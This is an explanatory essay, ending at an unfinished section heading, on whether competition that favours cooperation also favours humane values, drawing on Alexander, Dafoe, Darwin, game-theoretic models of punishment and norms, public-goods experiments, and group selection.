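# Selection for Cooperation Versus Selection for Humane Values

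## The fear that competition destroys values, and the reply from cooperation

Cooperation means doing one's part in a joint arrangement, whether a harvest or a massacre, despite some disadvantage to oneself. Humane values are a concern, held for its own sake, for the welfare and freedom of individuals, including the weak and outsiders. The relationship between the two matters to an old dispute about selection, which here means any process in which some variants (genes, norms, firms, AI systems) spread because they survive, multiply or win more often. Some people fear that unrestrained competition will eventually strip away everything humans care about. A common reply is that competition also produces cooperation, because groups whose members work together beat groups whose members do not. Charles Darwin wrote about both sides in 1871, and writers on the long-term future of technology have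 returned to the dispute since about 2000.

### How a value disappears

Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known recent statement of the fear. It collects fourteen cases in which people follow their own incentives and arrive at a result that hardly any of them wants. Alexander calls these cases multipolar traps, "multipolar" because there are many parties and nobody is in charge. He uses Moloch, the ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children in return for victory in war, as a symbol of the whole process.

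One of the cases is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. They breed, and within a few generations there are ten thousand rats and no food for more. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Suppose, for illustration, that the sect starts as one rat in a thousand and leaves 5 per cent more surviving descendants per generation than the other rats. It makes up half the island after about 142 generations and 99.9 per cent after about 283. Art almost disappears, even if no rat dislikes it, and the island is as crowded and hungry as before.

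Stripped of the rats, the argument runs like this:

1. Many parties compete for something that decides who survives or grows, such as food, customers or territory.
2. One of them finds a way to give up some other good (leisure, decent wages, clean water) for an advantage in that contest.
3. Those who make the trade spread. The rest copy them or disappear.
4. Once everyone has made the trade, the advantage cancels out. Relative positions are back where they were, minus the good.
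5. Nobody can bring the good back alone, since whoever tries falls behind.

New techniques keep creating new trades of this kind, so the steps repeat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, called this value erosion: the loss of values because those who hold them lose out to those who do not. He started from the narrower problem that developers racing to build advanced AI have a reason to cut corners on safety, because caution slows them down. The same pressure applies to any human value that reduces performance. He gave privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as possible present-day examples. Dafoe (2022) added a case from Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for Congress, in which Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by warning that a break-up would strengthen Chinese firms. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that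 a group whose rival has found an advantage must either adopt the same practice or lose its resources to the fitter group.

The steps require strong competition and a real trade-off at step 2. Often one or the other is missing, which is how Alexander explains why competition has not already destroyed human values. He names four restraints. The first is spare resources, which let people do things that do not help them win. The second is physical limits, which make some cruelties counterproductive, since even a slave must eat and sleep. The third is that businesses and politicians have to satisfy customers, workers and voters to some degree. His example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation that cannot let quality fall too far or Americans will stop buying, and cannot let wages fall too far or Ethiopians will stop picking. He thinks this restraint is fragile. If five workers compete for every job,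 or robots become able to pick coffee, the plantation no longer has to satisfy its pickers. The fourth is coordination, the only one he counts as a good reason for hope.

Two centuries of fierce economic and military competition have left people richer and freer, at least in many countries, which appears to count against this fear. Dafoe replies that the favourable record is shorter than it seems. Life did not obviously improve after earlier technological revolutions such as the adoption of farming, and the gains since industrialisation may have come because machines made human labour more valuable and states needed educated, willing citizens. If so, the gains depended on conditions that AI could remove. Dafoe offers this explanation as a conjecture ("may be attributable"), but it shows that a favourable record is compatible with the mechanism he fears.

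### The reply: cooperators beat lone competitors

Darwin gave the classic form of the reply in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that high moral standards give a man and his children little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but that a tribe in which many people stood by one another and put the tribe's welfare before their own "would be victorious over most other tribes". Because tribes have supplanted other tribes throughout history, he expected moral standards to rise. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog essay answering Alexander, is similarly optimistic but argues differently, claiming that niceness can triumph if we assume that people are 95 per cent selfish rather than wholly selfish. Some researchers now expect cooperation to emerge in the same way among large numbers of competing AI systems.

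The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, shows the difficulty such a reply has to overcome. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell in the table gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Row does better by defecting either way, and so does Column. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing only their own choice.

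The public goods game extends the problem to more people. Each player may pay into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all the players. If four players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, each token paid in returns only 0.4 to the payer. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone pays in everything, and with 20 if nobody pays. If only one player holds back, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. As long as the multiplier is above one and below the number of players, the group does best when everyone pays, but each player does best by not paying.

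Researchers have described several ways that cooperation can survive competition. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Repeated dealings can also sustain cooperation. Suppose two players in the table above meet again with probability *w* after each round, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *w*), while defecting at once is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperation holds when *w* is at least one half. Reputation can sustain cooperation among people who seldom meet the same partner twice, provided that others learn how they behaved. Punishment changes the payoffs directly. The free rider in the public goods game gains 12 tokens by holding back, so a sure fine of more than 12 makes paying in the better choice, though someone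 must bear the cost of imposing it. Where groups compete, those with more cooperators may outlast, absorb or inspire the others, even if free riders do well inside each group.

The reply is right that cooperation can arise among self-interested parties and that competition between groups can promote it. Alexander would not deny this. He lists governments, guilds, friendships, religions and criminal organisations as institutions that keep people out of traps, but he raises two doubts. The people who run these institutions are themselves competing for jobs and status, and a society that prevents ruinous competition within its borders still has rivals outside them.

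Cooperation does not address every part of the fear. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, separates two problems that he thinks Alexander conflates. In the first, competition leaves all parties worse off than some available alternative, as in an arms race or the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone has a reason to want an agreement, and Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology will make agreements easier to reach. In the second, some values are worse at competing, and better bargaining will not solve this. An agent that refuses to lie or to exploit others may lose to one that has no such scruple. Carlsmith's extreme example is "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as they can, and so have no interest in agreeing to stop. He acknowledges that it is uncertain whether anything like a locust would win, which depends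 among other things on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

### The missing premise

Even where cooperation does win, the reply needs a further step. A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. With that word the inference reads:

1. Selection favours cooperation.
2. Cooperation needs norms.
3. Therefore selection favours humane norms.

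The first two lines imply that selection favours norms that sustain cooperation. The third line, about humane norms, follows only if we add the premise that humane norms generally sustain cooperation better than the alternatives do. That premise may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and evidence that cooperation succeeds is not by itself evidence for it.

Cooperation in these games need not be humane, because the payoffs count only what the players get. If the two prisoners are robbers, they cooperate by staying silent, and the payoffs leave out the people they robbed. Alexander's own example of a solution to the dilemma is a mob boss who threatens to shoot whoever talks. Likewise, the common pot could pay for a flood wall or a raid on the next village without changing the players' payoffs.

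Members can suffer from their own arrangement too. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys and enforces the rules for fear of being killed by the others. By the definition above, this is a very high degree of cooperation, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have shown in a formal model that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in this way. But a neighbouring country whose citizens spent those eight hours working would soon be richer and better armed, so competition between groups might well remove such a wasteful norm.

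Darwin's example is harder to dismiss, because in it the cruelty is useful. He held that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough, though he did not think it would be the same as ours. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and "no one would think of interfering". Worker bees do kill the drones, their brothers, and queens kill rival queens. Elsewhere in the book Darwin explains this hatred between close relatives as having been "of service to the community". The people he imagines cooperate closely, and the unmarried women would feel real guilt if they failed to kill their brothers. The thought experiment does not show how often human competition produces anything similar,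 and humans do not reproduce like bees, but it does give a case in which the first two lines of the inference hold and the third fails.

Darwin's account of the victorious tribe has the same gap. He credits the tribe's success to patriotism, fidelity, obedience, courage and sympathy, of which only sympathy is clearly humane. A tribe could be strong in the other four and merciless to its neighbours. He also thought that early peoples judged actions by their effect on the tribe, not on the species or the individual member. His evidence, largely travellers' reports about peoples he called savages, is weak by present standards. In his view, concern for all nations and for animals came later, through reason, habit, teaching and example. He said that success in the struggle for life had contributed to humanity towards animals "in a quite subordinate degree, or not at all". So Darwin, who gave the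 classic reply, did not rely on selection alone to explain kindness to strangers and animals.

Defenders of the reply can try to support it by arguing that decent treatment gets more out of people. Alexander reports an argument from John Moes, a historian of slavery, that owners in the ancient world often paid slaves wages and let them buy their freedom because nobody can watch a slave all the time and whipping is a bad way to get skilled work done. Dafoe makes the same type of argument about educated, free labour in modern economies. If these arguments are right, competition can favour better treatment, which matters a great deal to the people who receive it. But the owner's concern is instrumental, since he cares about the slave's comfort as a means to output. Intrinsic concern, caring about someone for their own sake, would continue when the output stopped. Carlsmith has this worry about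 the hope that love and friendship will survive because cooperation is advantageous. He grants it "maybe a little bit", but points out that people are not nice to the weak.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether cooperation wins, whether norms compatible with human life survive, and whether the surviving norms are good.

The first question is whether cooperation succeeds under competition, and game theory, experiments and history all provide evidence on it. The second is whether humane values survive, and the answer could be no even if cooperation succeeds, because the cooperators might not be human. Firms run entirely by machines might keep their contracts with each other perfectly in an economy that had no use for human workers or customers. Norms that depend on human labour must at least leave room for people to eat, rest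 and raise children. But this is a weak requirement, since even a plantation meets it if the owner sets food and sleep at whatever level yields the most cotton.

The third question is how the norms treat individuals, including those whose contribution nobody needs. The answers differ in Darwin's imagined hive, where cooperation has won and the community survives, but the brothers have been killed.

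## How punishment can hold any norm in place

In their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, the anthropologist Boyd and the ecologist Richerson modeled peer punishment as an explanation for how large groups of unrelated people cooperate. In peer punishment, group members accept a loss themselves to make a rule-breaker worse off. The "Anything Else" in the title includes rules that do nobody any good, like those of Alexander's country of electric shocks.

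### Why large groups need punishment

Two people can keep each other cooperating by threatening to stop, but this threat works badly in larger groups. In *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, the philosopher Sripada (2005) explains why with a group of ten in which each member cooperates only as long as all the others do. If one defects, the other nine can respond only by defecting too, which hurts them as well as the defector. If the members tolerate one or two defectors, those who benefit without contributing do better than the rest, and their numbers grow. If they tolerate none, a single honest mistake ends cooperation for everyone. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) put the practical limit for this kind of cooperation at around ten people, unless the members are close relatives.

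A fine or a beating falls on the culprit alone, so punishment can work in much larger groups. It can also enforce many more kinds of rule. Sripada points out that a man cannot stop his neighbour from beating a child by beating his own. Nor can people deter incest, eating forbidden foods or neglecting rituals by doing the same in return. Punishment need not resemble the offence, so people can shame, shun, fine or hit someone for breaking any rule.

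Punishment can therefore enforce harmful rules, but it can also protect people who have nothing to bargain with. A child with violent parents has nothing to withhold from them to make them stop, but neighbours can enforce a rule that protects the child by shaming the parents.

### The 1992 model

In Boyd and Richerson's game, as Sripada describes it, many players meet repeatedly, and each round has two phases. In the first phase, every player either cooperates or defects, with payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, each player may punish any of the others, which lowers the punisher's payoff by *k* and the target's by *h*. Each player follows a fixed strategy rather than reasoning about what to do, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common in the next generation.

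Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by *k*. A player who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others avoids this loss and still benefits from an orderly group. Boyd and Richerson found two ways around this problem.

A single punisher may gain more from the others' cooperation than it loses by forcing them all to cooperate. Punishers can then survive alongside players who cooperate only after being punished, and sometimes alongside players who cooperate but never punish. Henrich and Boyd note that punishers remain a modest share of the population in this case. A useless rule could not survive this way, because the punisher's reward is the benefit of cooperation.

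The other solution is a strategy that Boyd and Richerson called moralistic. A moralist cooperates, punishes anyone who does not, and also punishes anyone who fails to punish, which is called second-order punishment. When nearly everyone is a moralist and the penalties are large enough, people who defect or who cooperate without punishing lose more than they save. No other strategy does better than the moralistic one while it is rare, so the moralistic strategy is roughly what biologists call evolutionarily stable.

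The moralists' success does not depend on what the rule requires. Sripada shows this by renaming the two moves "comply" and "violate" and letting compliance have any effect on the players. If the penalties are severe enough, following the rule is still each player's best choice. The review *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment and reputation can stabilise. Using a separate model, Gintis similarly concluded in *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (2001) that norms can persist even when they lower the payoffs of both the individual and the group.

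### A worked example

A simplified example, which is not Boyd and Richerson's own model, shows where the benefit of a rule drops out of the calculation. In a group of *n* members, complying with the rule lowers the complier's payoff by *c* and adds *b*/*n* to the payoff of every member, including the complier, so *b* is the total effect on the group. If *b* is negative, each act of compliance harms the group. Each of the other members fines a rule-breaker *p*.

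If everyone complies, each member ends with *b* − *c*. A member who breaks the rule alone saves *c*, gives up the *b*/*n* that their own compliance would have brought them, and pays *n* − 1 fines. Compliance is therefore stable when

(*n* − 1)*p* > *c* − *b*/*n*.

Take a group of 20, with a cost of 1 and fines of 0.1, and compare a helpful rule with an equally harmful one.

| | Helpful rule, *b* = 4 | Harmful rule, *b* = −4 |
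|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule, before fines | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Total fines for breaking it | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Each member's payoff if all comply | 3 | −5 |
| Payoff of a lone rule-breaker | 1.9 | −5.7 |
| Each member's payoff with no norm | 0 | 0 |

Both rules are stable. Under the harmful one, every member loses 5 compared with having no norm, and a member who stops complying while the others continue loses a further 0.7. With the same fines, the group could sustain any rule with *b* above −18, and just above that point each member would lose almost 19.

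The benefit makes a small difference. The helpful rule needs 9 of the other 19 members to punish breaches, and the harmful rule needs 13. But this advantage comes only from the complier's own share of the benefit, *b*/*n*, which shrinks as the group grows. With 1,000 members and the same *b* and *c*, a member gains 0.996 by breaking the helpful rule and 1.004 by breaking the harmful one, so the choice of whether to comply is almost the same under both.

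The example so far assumes that members will fine rule-breakers, which favors the harmful rule. If fining a rule-breaker costs *k*, members need a reason to do it. Moralists provide that reason by also fining anyone who doesn't punish. With one rule-breaker in the group, a member who refuses to punish saves *k* but receives fines totaling 1.8 from the 18 remaining members. Members will therefore punish as long as *k* is below 1.8, whether the rule is helpful or harmful.

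### The folk theorem

Game theorists had a more general result of this kind before 1992, which they called the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. The theorem is that if the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than the worst outcome the others could force on them.

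The exact statement needs a definition of that worst outcome. Let *g<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) be player *i*'s payoff in one round when the players choose the actions *a*. The others try to hold *i* down, and *i* makes the best possible reply. This gives *i* a floor of

*m<sub>i</sub>* = min over the others' strategies of [max over *i*'s own actions of *g<sub>i</sub>*].

A set of average payoffs (*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>n</sub>*) is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of joint actions. In 1986 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a strong version of the folk theorem. They showed that if feasible payoffs satisfy *v<sub>i</sub>* > *m<sub>i</sub>* for every player, and the players' discount factor (the weight they give to the next round relative to the present one) is below 1 but close enough to it, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those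 average payoffs. The threats in this equilibrium are credible, meaning that players would want to carry them out if the occasion arose. For more than two players, the theorem also requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, which lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the offender.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much the theorem permits. Each player can guarantee at least 1 per round by defecting. Suppose Row cooperates in every round and Column in every second round, and any departure from this pattern leads both to defect for good. Row averages 1.5 per round and Column averages 4. If the chance of another round is always at least 0.85, neither can gain by departing from the pattern. So stable cooperation between self-interested players need not be fair, even when there are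 only two of them and neither can impose a fine.

Row is at least better off than under permanent mutual defection. Reciprocity cannot hold a player to anything worse in this game, because mutual defection gives each player the floor, the lowest payoff that others can force on them. Fines remove this protection by lowering the floor. In the worked example with the harmful rule, the rest of the group can hold a member down to −5.7 by continuing to follow the rule and fining that member in every round. Under the rule, each member gets −5, which is above this floor but far below the 0 they would get with no norm. The power to punish therefore adds equilibria in which every member would be better off without the arrangement.

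The theorem applies to good equilibria as well as bad ones, but it doesn't predict which one a group will reach or how likely either kind is.

### Who would punish the people who do not punish?

Critics can reasonably doubt that real people behave like moralists. Henrich and Boyd doubted it too, although Boyd had co-written the 1992 paper. They asked whether people really punish those who fail to punish those who fail to punish, and so on without end, and wrote that the infinite series "seems like a mathematical trick". They also saw problems with the usual alternatives. Some authors assume that a state does the punishing, but people cooperated before there were states. Others assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but even a small loss gives people a reason to leave it to someone else.

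In their own model, people tend to copy whoever is doing best, but they also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. Copying the successful works against punishment, because people who never punish do better than those who do. When nearly everyone complies, though, this advantage is small because there is hardly anyone to punish. Second-order punishment is needed even less often, because one person must break the rule by mistake and another must mistakenly let it pass. The advantage of not punishing shrinks further at each higher level, until even a slight tendency to follow the majority outweighs it and sustains punishment at that level. This makes punishment at the level below worthwhile, and so on down to compliance with the original rule.

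With *N* people in a group, a chance *e* that someone makes a mistake, a cost *φ* to punish and a cost *ρ* to the person punished, the weight that people must give to copying the majority, as against copying the successful, is approximately

(*eφ*/*ρ*)(*Ne*)<sup>*i*−1</sup>

for punishment to remain stable when there are *i* levels of it. For illustration, let groups have 20 members, let one action in a hundred be a mistake, and let being punished cost three times as much as punishing. Without any punishment, conformity would need a weight of more than 50 per cent to keep people cooperating. With one level of punishment it needs about 0.33 per cent, and with two levels about 0.07 per cent. The combined penalties from the group must normally also exceed the cost of cooperating.

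This makes widespread punishment more believable, but it does not make good norms more likely than bad ones. Henrich and Boyd wanted to explain cooperation, so they assumed that each cooperative act benefits the group by more than it costs. The benefit cancels out of their stability condition, because cooperators and defectors in the same group share it equally. Conformity could therefore hold a wasteful norm in place too, if the norm was already common.

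Sripada gives another reason why enforcing norms may take little effort or risk. Much punishment in small societies takes the form of gossip, blame and exclusion. Raising an eyebrow at a public gathering is easy and fairly safe, and it can do real damage to somebody's reputation. Gossip takes some effort and can provoke a backlash, but where people depend on each other for marriage, work and help, a small show of disapproval may be enough.

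### Norms that pay in another game

People may also enforce a norm without setting out to punish anyone. Salahshour (2022), in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms of cooperation*, models players who play a prisoner's dilemma and then a different game, either with the same partner or with a new one who has learned how they behaved. In the second game, players can treat those who cooperated in the first differently from those who did not.

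In a made-up example, cooperating in the first game lowers a player's payoff by 1. In the second game, two players each choose one of two meeting places. They get 3 each if both choose the good place, 1 each if both choose the poor place, and nothing if they choose different places. Everyone follows the custom of meeting cooperators at the good place and defectors at the poor one. A player who defects in the first game saves 1, but the next partner then goes to the poor place, and the defector does best to go there too. The defector gets 1 in the second game instead of 3, and so ends up 1 worse off than a cooperator. The partner has no reason to break the custom, since a player who goes to the good place alone would get nothing.

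The cooperative act's effect on its recipient never enters this calculation, because a defector receives the partner's act either way. If each act harms the recipient by 4, every player gets −4 − 1 + 3 = −2. They would all get 3 if they dropped the custom and still met at the good place, but no one can gain by dropping it alone. Salahshour's condition for games of this type requires that players lose less by cooperating than they gain by coordinating on the better outcome. The condition doesn't include the benefit of cooperating, so a norm that only harms the group can evolve.

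Whether such a norm gets started depends a good deal on the second game. When both players want to make the same choice, as with the meeting places, the norm evolves only from a narrow range of starting points, and it disappeared in simulations of structured populations. It evolves much more readily when the players need to make different choices. In the standard example, the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift. Each wants the other to dig, but would rather dig than stay stuck. Here people can develop a rule of giving way to those with a record of cooperating. The rule benefits the players by helping to settle who digs, and the behaviour that puts a player at a disadvantage in the first game evolves along with it.

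Salahshour concludes that harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, and gives honour killing and harmful religious customs as real examples of costly norms. The model shows that one mechanism could favour such practices, but does not establish that they began this way.

### Experiments with a wasteful norm

Experimenters had often found that people contribute more to a common pot when they can punish each other. Contributing was good for the group in those experiments, so the results could not show whether people tend to enforce good norms specifically or any norm. To find out, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the rate of return on contributions in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*.

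In one experiment, 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne played in 58 groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every member received 30 units and could put up to 20 of them into a shared pot. In some groups, each unit in the pot paid 0.25 to each of the four members, so contributing redistributed money without increasing the total. In others it paid 0.2, so each unit contributed returned only 0.8 to the group. In half the groups, members could then spend 1 unit to deduct 3 from another member. Members played anonymously, could not talk, and received new identifiers each round, which made it hard to retaliate for an earlier punishment.

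| Return per unit to each member | Effect of one unit on the group's total | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no change | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | loss of 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Punishment raised contributions by a statistically significant amount in both settings. Without punishment, contributions started fairly high and then fell, whereas with it they settled at a higher level. About 72 per cent of those who could punish did so at least once. Their behaviour mostly matched what is seen in ordinary public goods games, with members who gave more than the average of their three partners doing most of the punishing and those who gave less receiving most of it.

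In the groups where contributing was wasteful, members who could punish earned 10.8 units (about 43 Australian cents) less over the whole experiment than those who could not, before counting the cost of punishment. They contributed an extra 2.7 units per round for 20 rounds and lost 0.2 on each unit. The punishment itself probably destroyed more. These groups handed out an average of 39 penalty points over the first 19 rounds. Each point cost the punisher and the target 4 units combined, so the average loss was about 39 units per member. A few very punitive groups raised that average, and the median group handed out only 12 points.

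The effect is real but limited. Members contributed about a sixth of what they could have in the wasteful condition, and many gave very little. The rule also differed from the one in the worked example, where each act of compliance hurts everybody. Here, each unit contributed gave 0.2 to each of the other three members but cost the giver 0.8, more than the others gained in total. Abbink and colleagues compare this to exchanging Christmas presents, which is both generous and wasteful.

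People might punish low contributors without believing in any norm. They could be extorting money, since each unit another member contributes earns the punisher 0.2. When Abbink and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, most mentioned fairness or raising contributions, and very few mentioned revenge. But an extortionist might also mention raising contributions, and people can give flattering accounts of themselves afterwards.

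They therefore ran a second experiment with 115 people, who read the instructions for the wasteful game and rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution would be. Participants could earn 10 dollars by choosing the rating that others chose most often, so they had a reason to report what they thought the group believed instead of their own opinion. Some rated the first round, while others saw how a real group had played 19 rounds and rated the last one.

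More than half of participants said that contributing nothing was very inappropriate. They tended to rate contributions below 5 units as inappropriate and those above 5 as appropriate, even though contributing nothing was best for the group. This held whether or not the instructions mentioned punishment, so participants seem to have already held the norm. People who had seen 19 rounds of play were more tolerant of giving nothing, but the change was statistically significant only when the game had no punishment. Among those who saw a game with punishment, people who had watched a more punitive group judged giving nothing more harshly (a correlation of about 0.67 in magnitude). This fits the idea that punishment keeps a norm from fading, although the sample was small, at 30 people.

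Abbink and colleagues do not claim to know why participants acted as they did. Some may have followed a social norm, which binds people who expect others to share it. Others may have held a moral conviction that one should be generous, whatever others thought, or wanted to repay kindness and penalize meanness. The ratings cannot reliably distinguish these motives. The researchers think that both norms and convictions probably influenced participants, with committed givers setting an example for the rest. They also leave open whether the norm was one of fairness ("I gave, so you should") or of plain generosity.

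Their other open question is how long destructive norms last. Behaviour in the wasteful condition had settled by about round ten, so they thought 20 rounds were enough for their purpose. But the session took about an hour, and participants could not discuss the rule, agree to drop it or join another group, as people outside a laboratory sometimes can. Abbink and colleagues conclude that a harmful norm can remain stable once punishment has established it, and call for more work on how stable such norms are and how people might change them.

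### Rewards can do the same

Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, ran a similar game, but members kept the same identifiers throughout, so they could build reputations and respond to how particular people had treated them. Each unit contributed again returned only 0.8 to the group. After each round of contributions, some groups could punish, some could reward, and some could do both. A member could spend 4 points to take 12 from another member when punishing, or to give them 12 when rewarding.

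| Options after contributing | Average contribution | Average final payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 29.22 |
| Punishment only | 5.40 | 25.90 |
| Reward only | 7.19 | 40.56 |
| Both | 10.77 | 36.56 |

The chance to reward raised contributions and kept them from falling over time. The chance to punish had no statistically significant effect on contributions, which fits poorly with what Abbink and colleagues found. One reason may be that participants in the punishment-only groups seldom punished, perhaps because their targets could recognise them and retaliate later. The study was also small, with eight or nine groups for each version, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

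Groups that could reward ended up better off despite wasting more money on the pot, because each reward cost the giver 4 points and gave the recipient 12. If all the members had rewarded one another in every round and put nothing in the pot, each would have earned 54 points per round. Instead, they gave more rewards to those who contributed more. In the groups that could both punish and reward, higher contributions went with higher earnings, though there were only eight such groups.

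Kamijo and colleagues worried that participants had not understood that the pot lost money. In a second study, they made some participants work out the payoffs for themselves. Contributions fell, but they remained high where members could punish and reward. They suggest that people follow a wasteful norm to build good relations, expecting others to be kind to them later. Salahshour's players follow their norm for much the same reason.

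A wasteful norm may thus belong to a set of practices that is worth having as a whole. Contributions to the pot wasted money, yet the final payoffs alone would suggest that the custom made people richer. That would not show that the waste was necessary, because the participants could have kept the rewards and dropped the contributions. But each had reason to expect fewer rewards if they alone stopped contributing.

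### What can persist and what is likely to arise

The stability result applies to a norm that most people already follow. In the worked example, having no norm is also stable. A lone punisher in a group of 20 would have to fine 19 people, and a lone complier would take on the burden of the rule for little or no benefit. In Henrich and Boyd's model, too, a population with neither cooperation nor punishment can stay that way indefinitely. So the result shows that a terrible norm could last, but it doesn't estimate how many there will be.

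Boyd later made this point against theories that explain only how cooperation stays stable. In *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) wrote that repeated dealings with rewards and punishments can stabilise "prosocial helping, ruthless spite, and everything in between". They therefore asked when cooperative strategies could spread while still rare, using a model of forager bands within larger groups that share a language. The first few cooperators can gain only if they happen to live with other cooperators, which is more likely when the people in a language group are related.

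In this model, whether cooperators can spread depends on the size of the benefit. In one case, bands have ten people, and cooperators continue as long as at least three members cooperated last time. If the benefit is only twice the cost, cooperators can never spread when they start out rare, however often the members meet. If the benefit is four or eight times the cost, they can, given enough meetings and relatedness. The benefit of a practice may therefore matter a lot to whether it could have spread in the first place, even if it matters little to whether the practice persists once everyone enforces it.

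This partly supports the hope that cooperation and decent norms go together, because practices that begin among a few people and spread because of their advantages will tend to be good for those people. The support is limited because the model describes inherited strategies in small bands and, like the games described earlier, includes only benefits to the players, so raiding could spread as well as sharing food. Competition between groups might also remove wasteful norms like the one in Alexander's country. The political scientist James Fowler has challenged the "anything else" result for cases where people can decline to take part.

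A harmful norm can also begin as a good one, without anyone inventing a harmful rule and persuading the group to adopt it. The students in Melbourne had presumably learned to contribute in situations where contributing helps, and they kept penalising each other for holding back after the experimenters changed the rate of return. A rule about sharing water, marrying young or avenging insults could similarly outlast the conditions that made it useful.

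## What competition between groups selects for

A norm that punishment keeps stable inside a group can still disappear if the group does. Groups with different norms compete for land, members and trade. Some grow, absorb their neighbours or are imitated, and others break up. Researchers call this group selection, or cultural group selection when the traits that spread are learned rather than inherited. Boyd and Richerson had found that punishment could stabilise almost any norm, so punishment alone could not explain why cooperative norms are so common. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, describes the usual explanation, equilibrium selection. Imitation, reward and punishment lead different groups to different stable norms, and the more cooperative groups then outcompete the rest.

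### Selection between groups and within them

In the early 1970s the theorist George Price worked out an equation that separates competition between groups from competition inside them. Take a population that lives in groups of equal size. Let *z<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if member *i* of group *j* cooperates and 0 otherwise. Let *w<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of copies that this member leaves in the next round, whether the copies are children or imitators. The averages for group *j* are *z<sub>j</sub>* and *w<sub>j</sub>*, and the averages for the whole population are *z̄* and *w̄*. If copying is faithful, the change in the share of cooperators, Δ*z̄*, satisfies

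*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w<sub>j</sub>*, *z<sub>j</sub>*) + E[Cov<sub>*j*</sub>(*w<sub>ij</sub>*, *z<sub>ij</sub>*)].

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The between-group term, Cov(*w<sub>j</sub>*, *z<sub>j</sub>*), is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more copies per member. The within-group term is the covariance inside each group, averaged over all groups by E, and is negative if free riders do better than cooperators in the same group. If copying were unfaithful, the equation would need another term for changes made during copying.

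Suppose one group of ten has eight cooperators and another has two. Each member leaves one copy of itself, plus a bonus equal to the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it cooperates.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Copies left by each cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Copies left by each free rider | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Average copies per member | 1.64 | 1.16 |
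| Share of cooperators afterwards | 78.0% | 17.2% |

Cooperators' share falls within each group but rises from 50 to 52.9 per cent in the whole population, because the more cooperative group grows faster. In the equation, the between-group term is 0.072 and the within-group term is −0.032. Their sum, divided by the average of 1.4 copies, gives the rise of 0.029. If cooperating reduced a cooperator's own copies by 0.5 instead of 0.2, the within-group term would outweigh the between-group term and cooperators would fall to 47.2 per cent of the population. If people moved between groups until each had five cooperators, the between-group term would be zero.

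Because migration evens out groups in this way, most biologists doubt that group selection on genes has done much to produce cooperation. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* lists the conditions that suit it best: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and failed groups that leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Group selection on learned norms doesn't require all of these conditions. A newcomer who faces fines for breaking the local rule has a reason to adopt it, so groups can stay different even when people move between them. If enough members punish breaches, those who comply also do better than those who don't, and selection within the group no longer works against the norm.

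The between-group term then determines which norms spread. People's health, freedom and contentment affect the result only if they change how many copies those people or their group leave.

### A simulation of groups at war

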